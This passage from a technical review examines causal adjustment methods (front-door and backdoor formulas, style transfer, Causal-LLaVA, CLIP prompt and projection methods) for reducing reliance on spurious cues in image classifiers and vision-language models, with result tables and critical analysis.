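The classifier in the second row follows the causal effect and is perfectly stable, but in the new setting it makes about five times as many errors as the classifier that uses a consequence of the label. If objects cause images, an animal's shape is such a consequence. Jalaldoust and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, compute the highest error rate compatible with the data and the graph and look for the classifier that minimizes it, instead of looking for a single invariant quantity.

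### Three assumptions and an estimator

To get past the third proposition, Mao and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Decomposition.** The image consists of the target feature x_T and lower-level signals w, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers. U affects w but not x_T directly, x_T is a function of w, and only x_T affects the label.
- **Sufficient representation.** A network turns the image into a representation r that keeps everything about x_T, so images with different target features get different representations.
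- **Selective prediction.** A second network receives r from one image and the whole of another image x′. It predicts what the true labelling process would give for the first image's x_T together with the second image's w′.

The estimator then takes four steps.

1. Split the image: P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x_T, w)).
2. Drop w, which affects the label only through x_T: P(y|do(x_T)).
3. Apply the backdoor formula inside the image. The backdoor path x_T ← w ← U → Y runs through w, so adjusting for w blocks it: Σ_w′ P(y|x_T, w′)P(w′).
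4. Replace x_T with r and w′ with another image: **P(y|do(x)) = Σ_r P(r|x) Σ_x′ P(y|r,x′)P(x′)**

The decomposition weakens the justification for the third step. If w fully determines x_T, the signals from a landbird's picture never occur with a waterbird's shape, so overlap fails for most of the pairs in the sum. For those pairs, the third step relies on the selective-prediction assumption that the network extrapolates correctly.

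Mao and colleagues try to make that true through the design of the network. The network cuts x′ into patches, which destroys the overall shape but keeps colour and texture, and passes them through three convolutional layers. It then joins the result to r and makes a prediction with two further layers. The network is supposed to take w from the patches and only x_T from r. But as with the artificial gender input, minimising the training error does not favour taking w from the patches over taking it from r.

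The choice of P(x′) also matters. The published algorithm draws x′ from the training set, but the accompanying text describes drawing it from random categories. On Waterbirds, 26% of the images drawn would show water if sampled from the training set, compared with 50% if sampled from random categories.

### The resemblance to front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment, the alternative for unobserved confounders, needs a mediator M that meets three conditions:

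1. Every directed path from X to Y goes through M.
2. No unblocked backdoor path connects X and M.
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The formula is P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′)P(x′). The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of M on Y, adjusting for X. The outer sum accounts for the effect of X on M.

Suppose a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and patients' wealth, which isn't recorded, affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Half of the patients take the drug. Blood pressure is low in 80% of them and in 30% of the others.

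| Recovery rate | Took the drug | Did not take it | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| High blood pressure | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The raw recovery rates are 84% with the drug and 49% without it. The front-door formula uses the last column instead, which gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% with the drug and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% without it, so 20 of the 35 points of difference come from wealth.

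With r in place of m, the formula is the same as Mao and colleagues' estimator, and they note the similarity in a footnote. But r is not a true mediator, because the annotators never see the network's representation. r stands in for the part of the image that the annotators use.

### Results on digits, birds and ImageNet

The table gives accuracy. The full method draws 256 other images and 10 samples of the representation for each test image. The single-pass version has the same network and training but makes only one prediction. In the coloured digits, the background colour is correlated with the digit in training but not in the main test. The SimCLR network learned from unlabelled images, and the ResNet-50 from labelled ones.

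| Test | Ordinary training | Single pass | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, same colour pattern as in training | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Coloured digits, changed colour pattern | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds, same mix as in training | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-9, misleading backgrounds, SimCLR | 27.7% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
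| Art and cartoons of ImageNet classes, SimCLR | 37.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| Art and cartoons of ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, SimCLR | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

On the digits, the best competing method was GenInt, which simulates interventions with an image generator and reached 29.6%. On art and cartoons, RSC beat the full method with two of the three networks trained on labelled images. RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most during training. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks trained on labels may have lost some of the target feature, which would violate their second assumption.

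The single pass, without averaging, produced about 70% of the gain on the digits with a changed colour pattern and about 75% of the gain on Waterbirds. Averaging added the remaining 12.6 and 6.3 points, respectively. The single-pass gain came from the architecture, the training and the representation. For the digits, the representation came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without seeing any labels, so the labels could not bias it towards colour over shape. A plain classifier on the same representation would show how much the representation alone contributes.

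On the digits, averaging had the effect expected from the theory. It lowered accuracy by 14.5 points where colour was still a reliable guide and raised it by 12.6 points where it was not, the same trade-off as in the hair-colour calculation. This comparison is cleanest if the single pass used patches from the test image itself. The algorithm would draw them from a random training image, but the single pass is unlikely to have done so, because it reached 97.4% accuracy. Patches from a random digit would usually have favoured the wrong label, and if the network's predictions did not depend on the patches, averaging over 256 images would have changed very little.

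Averaging accounts for the whole gain on art, cartoons and sketches with the three networks trained without labels. In all six of these comparisons, the single pass did worse than ordinary training, while the full method did better than ordinary training. Accuracy also rose with the number of images drawn, especially once there were more images than classes. Giving every test image the same fixed patches would show whether the gain depends on drawing many images or only on removing the test image's own patches.

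Model selection makes some of these scores optimistic. For art, cartoons and sketches, Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy on the validation images, with no separate test set. For digits and Waterbirds, they chose the model with the highest validation accuracy. The standard Waterbirds validation set pairs birds and backgrounds almost evenly, so choosing by plain accuracy on it would favour models that ignore the background.

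### How good is 77.9% on Waterbirds?

Mao and colleagues compare their 77.9% with 76.9% for group-robust training, which needs group labels. That baseline is weak, since the model fitted the training data perfectly, which Sagawa and colleagues had taken care to prevent, and *SAGE* lists 89.9% for the same method. The one-point lead is also small compared with the variation between runs. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, the worst-group accuracy of group-robust training had a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points across random seeds.

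Roder and Schweighofer chose their models by ordinary validation accuracy, without group labels. Their worst-group scores were 74.9% for ordinary training, 82.2% for group-robust training and 90.7% for last-layer retraining. Ordinary training came within three points of the 2022 causal method. Baseline scores differ between studies partly because some train the whole network and others build on a fixed representation, so the 26-point gain over ordinary training may not carry over to a well-tuned network.

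### An attempt to reuse the method

A replication with the original network and datasets is hard to find. The closest test is in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2024), which rebuilt the method as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary and randomly shifted images, with three runs each.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
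|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 73.9% | 59.9% | 47.1% | 28.4% |
| Rebuilt causal method | 68.2% | 50.7% | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| Gendron and colleagues' own method | 76.3% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 30.1% |

The rebuilt method did worse than a plain network in every comparison, but this is weak evidence about the original claim. The original argument relies on the small patch network's low capacity, and Gendron and colleagues replaced that network with a modified ResNet-18. Moving an object within the frame also doesn't break any association between a background and a label. Even the plain network's 73.9% is low, since Wang and colleagues' ordinary network reached 88.5% after training on a deliberately biased version of the same dataset.

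The method of Gendron and colleagues also averages over other images. The original algorithm pairs each training image with another of the same class, so the model can infer the label from the second image. Gendron and colleagues draw varied context images and mix those images' labels into the training target. Accuracy improved markedly when they used four context images instead of one. They also average over samples of the network's weights, but this hardly affected accuracy.

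### Style transfer

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, build the combined images explicitly. They treat the content of an image as the front-door mediator and borrow the style of other images. One version works on the features z and z′ of the two images:

z̃ = μ(z′) + σ(z′) × (z − μ(z)) / σ(z)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel across the image. The resulting features have the layout of the first image and the colour and texture statistics of the second, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Another version uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into phase (roughly, edges and outlines) and amplitude (roughly, style). It keeps the first image's phase and mixes the two amplitudes. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's outputs for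 the original image and for versions of it in the style of three training images.

The main test is PACS, which has 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The classifier trains on three of these styles and faces the fourth in testing. An ablation separates the steps:

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5% |
| Restyled images as extra training data | 84.8% |
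| Averaging in training | 84.9% |
| Averaging in training and testing | 86.8% |

Most of the gain comes from training on restyled images. Averaging during training adds almost nothing, while averaging at test time adds about two points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that test-time averaging helps because style transfer turns an unfamiliar style into one the classifier was trained on, an explanation that does not require front-door adjustment.

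The method follows the front-door formula only loosely. In the formula, P(y|m,x′) depends on x′ because x′ carries information about the hidden confounder, but a restyled image keeps the label of the image that supplied its content, whatever the style. Training on restyled images is therefore similar to training on animals pasted onto random backgrounds, and it requires the style transfer to preserve everything relevant to the label. At full strength, the transfer removed some of the images' content and accuracy fell. Nguyen and colleagues expect that an imperfect mediator would, at worst, reduce the method to ordinary training.

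### A gradient step in place of a second image

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, warn that a network may simply ignore the features of a second image. Their method, CICF, represents the second image by its effect on training:

1. Compute how the network's parameters θ would change after one training step on the image x′, giving θ − αg, where g is the gradient for x′ and α the step size.
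2. Take the prediction of the changed network for the original image as P(y|m,x′).
3. Approximate the average over all x′ by a single step along the average gradient. A sample from three clusters per class keeps this affordable.
4. Train the network so that its predictions are accurate after that step.

At test time the network makes one prediction without using a second image. The second step is the weak point because P(y|m,x′) describes how labels depend on two variables in the data, which is a different quantity from a network's output after a training step. The procedure is close to MAML, a method for learning good starting weights, and Li and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of why MAML works. They also found that features from early layers made the best mediator, which is surprising if the mediator should contain the meaning of the image.

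The next table compares average accuracy on PACS, Office-Home (65 classes of everyday objects in four styles) and Digits-DG (four collections of digits). CIRL is a competing method that combines Fourier mixing with other training techniques.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5% | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| MAML | 79.6% | not reported | 76.5% |
| CICF | 81.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
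| Both kinds of style transfer | 86.8% | 66.4% | 81.3% |
| CIRL, published | 86.3% | 67.1% | 82.5% |
| CIRL, rerun by Nguyen and colleagues | 85.7% | 65.7% | 78.1% |

Whether style transfer beats CIRL depends on which of the last two rows is right. Much of style transfer's lead over CICF comes from the images used in training. With AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions, ordinary training reached 82.1% on PACS and CICF reached 85.3%.

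### Later methods

Recent image papers with unobserved confounders have mostly kept the front-door formula. *CausalFSFG* (2025) applies it to distinguishing similar categories using only a few examples. *Bridge* (2026) approximates it with the NWGM and a linear mapping, which leaves two averages to estimate, one of the mediator given the image and one of the image features over the whole dataset. A plain average over the dataset is the same for every test image, so it has the problem already described for fixed dictionaries. *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification* (2026) describes its mediator only as inspired by the front-door principle.

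The highest recent scores on Waterbirds come from replacing the backgrounds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out each bird, generate new backgrounds for it and train the network to represent all the versions alike. After group-robust training, the network reached 92.5% accuracy on the worst group.

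Roder and Schweighofer paste each bird onto the background of another training image, choosing the other image's class at random. This creates the pairs of x_T and w′ that the 2022 network could only extrapolate to. The method requires outside information, namely 287 images marked patch by patch as bird or background. When they removed every landbird on water and waterbird on land from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with group-robust training and 15.1% with last-layer retraining, but stayed at about 92% with pasted backgrounds.

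## Uses in models that combine images and language

A captioning model may mention chairs when an image shows a table without any, because most tables in its training data appeared with chairs. Researchers call this error object hallucination. Some have used backdoor adjustment to try to reduce it, along with similar errors in visual question answering and image-text matching.

### Captions, answers and matches

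A captioning model writes a description piece by piece, so each step is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. The parts of the formula vary with the task:

| Task | X | Y | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Image and the words so far | Next word | Which objects usually appear together |
| Question answering | Image and question | Answer | Habits in the training images and questions |
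| Finding the recipe for a photograph | Image, with a candidate recipe given | Similarity of the two | Ingredients |
| Classifying by text descriptions | Image | Class | Background, gender or other context |

Adjustment is harder for captioning than for hair-colour classification because a hair-colour classifier can ignore gender, but a caption should mention any chairs in the image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chairs appear in 80% of training images with a table and 10% of all images, and that captions mention chairs exactly when they are present. If x records only the table, adjusting for the presence of chairs lowers the probability of "chair" from 0.8 to 0.1. The adjusted model mentions absent chairs less often, but it also misses most of the real ones. If x is the whole image, it determines whether chairs are present, so overlap fails.

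*Causal-LLaVA* describes earlier causal methods for these tasks. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) applied them to conversations about a picture, and *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) applied them to captions. *Show, Deconfound and Tell* (2022) used backdoor adjustment both to detect objects and to write the caption. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) instead subtracted the direct effect of language bias from the answer.

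*Dual Causal Inference* (2026) answers medical questions using one confounder dictionary for images and another for questions. It does not compute the exact average over both dictionaries because running the model for every combination of entries would take too much computation. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's estimates of which objects are present as the confounder z, and aims to compute P(y|do(x),z). If z blocks every backdoor path, this equals P(y|x,z), an ordinary prediction for known objects. Not averaging over P(z) suits captioning better because the caption can still depend on what is in the picture.

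### Causal-LLaVA

LLaVA is an open model that describes images and answers questions about them. Its image network comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. A component called the projector converts the image features into input for a language model.

*Causal-LLaVA* plots the average features of dining tables and of the ten objects that most often appear with them. These averages were separated after CLIP's image encoder but close together after the projector and in the language model's last layer. The paper's explanation is that the projector learns similar representations for objects that often appear together, so that one object activates the others.

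The starting point is the backdoor formula with the NWGM and equal weights P(z) for the entries z of a confounder dictionary. This dictionary, D, contains the average features of each object category, computed from 5,000 samples of LLaVA's training data. The method then estimates the average entry as

E[z] ≈ softmax(x(DW_k)ᵀ/√σ) DW_v

Here x is the input, W_k and W_v are learned matrices, and σ is the length of the vectors. The softmax contains x, so the weights depend on the input and cannot be P(z). According to the appendix, this keeps the average from collapsing into a static vector, but the formula with P(z) does give a static vector. In effect, the module is an attention layer that adds a mixture of typical objects chosen to suit the image. One such module is in the projector, and another, with separate dictionaries for visual and textual features, is in the last layer of the language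 model.

The next table compares each model with and without the modules. The CHAIR benchmark counts invented objects in descriptions. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and its three sets of questions differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

| Measure | LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | LLaVA, 13 billion | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 33.0% → 30.9% | 30.3% → 28.2% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
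| Invented share of all objects mentioned | 9.5% → 9.2% | 8.7% → 8.5% | 14.9% → 14.8% |
| POPE, random objects | 71.70 → 72.72 | 78.60 → 79.54 | 87.34 → 88.18 |
| POPE, common objects | 67.15 → 67.92 | 74.09 → 75.21 | 86.13 → 86.65 |
| POPE, usual companions of the objects shown | 67.21 → 67.48 | 70.07 → 70.81 | 84.21 → 84.55 |

The last row is the most direct test of the causal account, and the gain there is the smallest of the three POPE gains for every model. If the modules removed the reliance on objects that appear together, they should help most when the question names an object that usually appears with those in the image.

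The paper highlights a 22.6% increase on MME, a test of perception, where the 13-billion-parameter model went from 711 to 872 points. LLaVA-1.5, which started from 1,509 points, gained only 0.9%. The share of real objects mentioned rose slightly in all three models, so the modules did not make the descriptions less complete.

In the ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model, the projector module alone lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 33.0% to 31.9%, and the module in the last layer lowered it to 32.7%. None of the ablations uses random vectors or fixed weights, so the benefit may come from the extra attention layers. Training of the original LLaVA version also used twice the official batch size and half the learning rate in its first phase, which may explain part of the difference.

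The causal argument also depends on the assumption that CLIP's features carry little bias, because CLIP learned from diverse data and stays fixed during LLaVA's training. But fixing a network does not remove the associations it has already learned, and tests of unmodified CLIP, described below, show that it relies strongly on backgrounds.

### Finding the recipe for a photograph

In *Towards Unbiased Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Food Image-to-Recipe Retrieval*, Wang, Ngo and Lim (2025) start with networks that turn photographs and recipes into vectors and rank recipes by their similarity to a photograph. These networks tend to match the main ingredients and overlook the minor ones. For example, two chicken dishes may differ only in ginger, which the photograph may not show.

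In their graph, the ingredients affect both the recipe R and the image I, the recipe affects the image, and the similarity S depends on R and I. They adjust for the ingredients:

P(S|do(I),R) = Σ_ing P(S|I,R,ing) P(ing|R)

The weights can validly depend on the recipe here, because the question concerns one given recipe and the intervention is on the image. But the adjustment changes nothing on this graph, because conditioning on the recipe already blocks both backdoor paths, I ← R → S and I ← Ing → R → S. P(S|I,R,ing) therefore equals P(S|I,R).

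The practical method departs further from the formula. With similarity defined as e_R·(e_I + e_ing), where each e is a vector, the sum becomes

e_R·(e_I + Σ_ing P(ing|R) e_ing)

The correct recipe is unknown during a search, so Wang and colleagues replace P(ing|R) with P(ing|I), the ingredient probabilities that a classifier predicts from the photograph. The weights therefore depend on the input again. The dictionary holds average vectors for the 500 most common ingredients, and the method uses only those with a predicted probability above 0.5, typically one to eight.

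This method adds the predicted ingredients to the image vector. Its aim is nearly the opposite of removing gender from a hair-colour classifier, because a recipe search should use ingredients.

The experiments use Recipe1M, with 238,999 pairs of photographs and recipes for training, and the existing networks H-T, TFood and VLPCook. The table shows the share of photographs for which the right recipe ranked first, without and with the module. The last column shows the results for H-T when perfect ingredient predictions are simulated.

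| Recipes to search | H-T | TFood | VLPCook | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.8% → 65.7% | 72.4% → 74.5% | 77.4% → 78.3% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 29.9% → 34.4% | 43.9% → 45.6% | 48.8% → 50.2% | 96.2% |
| 50,000 | 14.3% → 17.4% | 25.7% → 26.9% | 29.7% → 31.1% | 91.8% |

The gains are consistent and extend to dishes left out of training. When Wang and colleagues removed 78 dish categories, the module still improved the median rank of the correct recipe among 50,000, from 23 to 14 for pizza and from 15 to 8 for fried rice.

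They present the last column as what a network could achieve without bias. A simpler explanation is that a list of ingredients is almost enough to identify a recipe. Their own control supports this, because ranking recipes by the number of ingredients they share with the true list did about as well when the list was perfect. But the network was much less affected by errors in the list. It needed a simulated prediction accuracy of only 10% to rank the right recipe first for 20% of the photographs, while counting shared ingredients needed 50%.

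H-T performed far worse with the real classifier than with the simulated ones. At a simulated accuracy of 20%, it found the right recipe among 50,000 for 44.4% of the photographs. With the real classifier, whose F1 was between 30% and 40%, it did so for 17.4%. The two accuracy measures differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the simulated predictions come from the recipe and so include ingredients that are not visible in the photograph, which is all a real classifier has to work from.

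For the stronger networks, the choice of dictionary mattered about as much as the module. One dictionary from earlier work merges similar ingredients, such as Recipe1M's 494 kinds of cheese. Using it raised H-T's score on 10,000 recipes from 34.4% to 36.1%.

### Describing the context in words

CLIP can classify images without any training for the task. It compares the image with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a landbird", and picks the closest. Descriptions can also name a context, so the values of b can be phrases instead of learned vectors whose meaning nobody knows. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, use this in two steps:

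1. Estimate p(z|x), the probability of each context z given the image, from CLIP's scores for descriptions such as "on water".
2. Estimate p(y|x,z) from the scores for class and context together, then sum p(y|x,z)p(z|x) over the contexts.

This sum is the ordinary p(y|x), and An and colleagues do not call it backdoor adjustment. However, raising the temperature τ in their method moves it towards adjustment. In one version, the weights are proportional to exp(CLIP(z;x)/τ), where CLIP(z;x) is the score for the context z alone. A larger τ makes the weights more equal, and in the limit they no longer depend on the image.

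In an example with invented numbers, CLIP classifies a photo of a landbird on water. It assigns a probability of 95% to the background being water. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 if the descriptions mention water and 0.2 if they mention land.

| Weights | Weight on "water" | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely context only | 1 | 0.60 |
| τ = 1, ordinary prediction | 0.95 | 0.58 |
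| τ = 3 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| τ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Equal weights, backdoor adjustment | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Conditioning on the inferred context (first row) gives the prediction for birds on water and keeps whatever CLIP associates with water. It can still help the classifier interpret the image, for instance by indicating that the picture is upside down.

An and colleagues tested whether CLIP classifies altered photographs, such as flipped or blurred ones, more accurately when the text prompt names the alteration. Naming the correct alteration raised accuracy by 1.16 percentage points on average, and naming the one CLIP inferred raised it by 1.17. But a wrong description also raised accuracy by 0.57 points and a random string of characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain did not require correct information.

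Accuracy on the worst group improved in most cases, though unevenly. The table covers four versions of CLIP.

| CLIP version | Waterbirds, class only | Land or water added | More backgrounds | CelebA, class only | Gender added | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
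| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% | 62.0% | 65.1% | 69.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% | 77.4% | 74.3% | 80.8% |

The temperature had little effect on accuracy for ordinary photographs. Raising it to 3 increased accuracy on ImageNet from 68.59% to 68.70%, but ImageNet is not designed to test reliance on context.

Prompt ensembling, a common technique with CLIP, comes closer to backdoor adjustment. It averages the text vectors of several descriptions of the same class. CLIP's score is linear in the text vector, so averaging the vectors for "a landbird on land" and "a landbird on water" also averages the scores. Apart from a rescaling of the average vector, this is the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM) with equal weights, and it takes a single run. It may not remove the shortcut, though. If CLIP's vector for "waterbird" is already similar to its vectors for pictures of water,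 averaging over contexts doesn't remove that similarity.

### How far current models rely on spurious cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected questions on which misleading cues fool large models. One example is a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which suggests rain. They built the collection in stages:

1. They started with the 11,225 questions, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks, that the model GPT-4o got wrong.
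2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. An image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each question.
4. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

None of the 15 models tested answered more than 37.9% of the 124 original questions correctly, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On random questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. The generated pictures with the cue were easier, and the best score on them was 51.5%.

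Yang and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty, so these scores do not measure how often such cues mislead models. The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, though the filtering probably missed others. The other models' low scores do show that the same cues mislead models from different companies.

Instructing GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then ignore them raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Further training helped more. An open Llama model trained on the generated pictures improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on kinds of cue it had not seen in training, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that part of the models' normal performance comes from shortcuts. The models may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training pictures.

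Newer open models have the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested recognition of objects with and without their usual context. In the worst combination of object and context, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 46.3% of the time and the later Qwen3.5-9B 47.5%. In another test, on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object, an unmodified model reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases. The tests deliberately used pictures likely to cause these errors, and the models are fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

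Unexpected associations are harder to test for. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for them by automatically captioning a set of images. They then compare how often each item appears in the captions of the whole set and in those of the images that a model ranks highest for a query. Smiling faces were overrepresented among one model's top images for the query "good". Because captions contain errors, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by α − β, where α is the rate at which captions mention an item that is present and β the rate at which they mention one that is absent. If both error rates equal p, the multiplier is 1 − 2p, as in the text experiments. The measured association keeps its direction as long as α exceeds β.

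### Projection, prompt tuning and unlearning

Projection removes the directions that represent a context from CLIP's vectors. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, ask a language model which contexts might mislead a classifier, so they need neither images nor bias labels. If the columns of a matrix A are the text vectors of these contexts, the simple version multiplies every image and text vector by

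P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Unlike averaging over descriptions, this also removes the water from the vector for "waterbird". The full version learns P from generated scene descriptions. It brings descriptions of the same class in different contexts together and pushes descriptions of different classes in the same context apart.

The result depends on the language model's suggestions. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with suggestions from GPT-4o but 58.9% with those from a Llama model, which is below the 72.8% of unmodified CLIP.

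Prompt tuning adjusts the class descriptions, or their vectors, without changing the networks. *BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) does this separately for each test image. It splits each image into object and background, then optimises the text vectors so that the prediction agrees with the one for the object and differs from the one for the background. It also moves each class vector f_c towards the average over all classes, f̄, giving αf_c + (1 − α)f̄. By itself, this multiplies every class's score by α and adds the same amount to each, so it can change the predicted class only if the method rescales the vectors afterwards.

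Unlearning trains a model to forget an association. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* does this with a method called PURGE. The most successful version of PURGE trains the model to answer whether an object is present in a picture. It rewards "yes" when the object appears without its usual context and penalises "yes" when the context appears without the object. Both groups of pictures are atypical, so the method resembles an extreme form of balancing that leaves out the typical groups.

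PURGE cut the share of LLaVA-1.6's image descriptions that mention an invented object from 41.2% to 11.3%. A model can also lower this figure by mentioning fewer objects, and the main results do not include the share of real objects mentioned. The paper also reports conflicting results for the same model on another benchmark, MM-SpuBench (71.9% and 78.3%).

The methods report the following worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

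| Method | CLIP version | Unmodified CLIP | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PerceptionCLIP*, more backgrounds | ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 61.1% |
| *BiPrompt* | ViT-L/14 | 32.9% | 60.1% |
| *PRISM*, simple projection | ViT-L/14 | 36.4% | 69.5% |
| *PRISM*, learned projection | ViT-L/14 | 36.4% | 84.2% |
| PURGE | ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 79.6% |

PURGE trained on Waterbirds images and used their background labels, which the other methods did not need. The methods' starting scores also differ too much to rank them. Unmodified ViT-L/14 scores between 32.9% and 44.6%, and An and colleagues measured 16.1% for the ResNet-50 version that starts at 44.9% here. Different wording in the class descriptions may explain much of this variation.

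Nobody appears to have tested backdoor adjustment against these methods on the same model. Molahasani et al. and Gupta et al. do not include it among their baselines. The PURGE paper cites *Causal-LLaVA* but leaves it out of its main comparisons. *Causal-LLaVA* reports results only for general-purpose models and includes no other method for reducing hallucinations.
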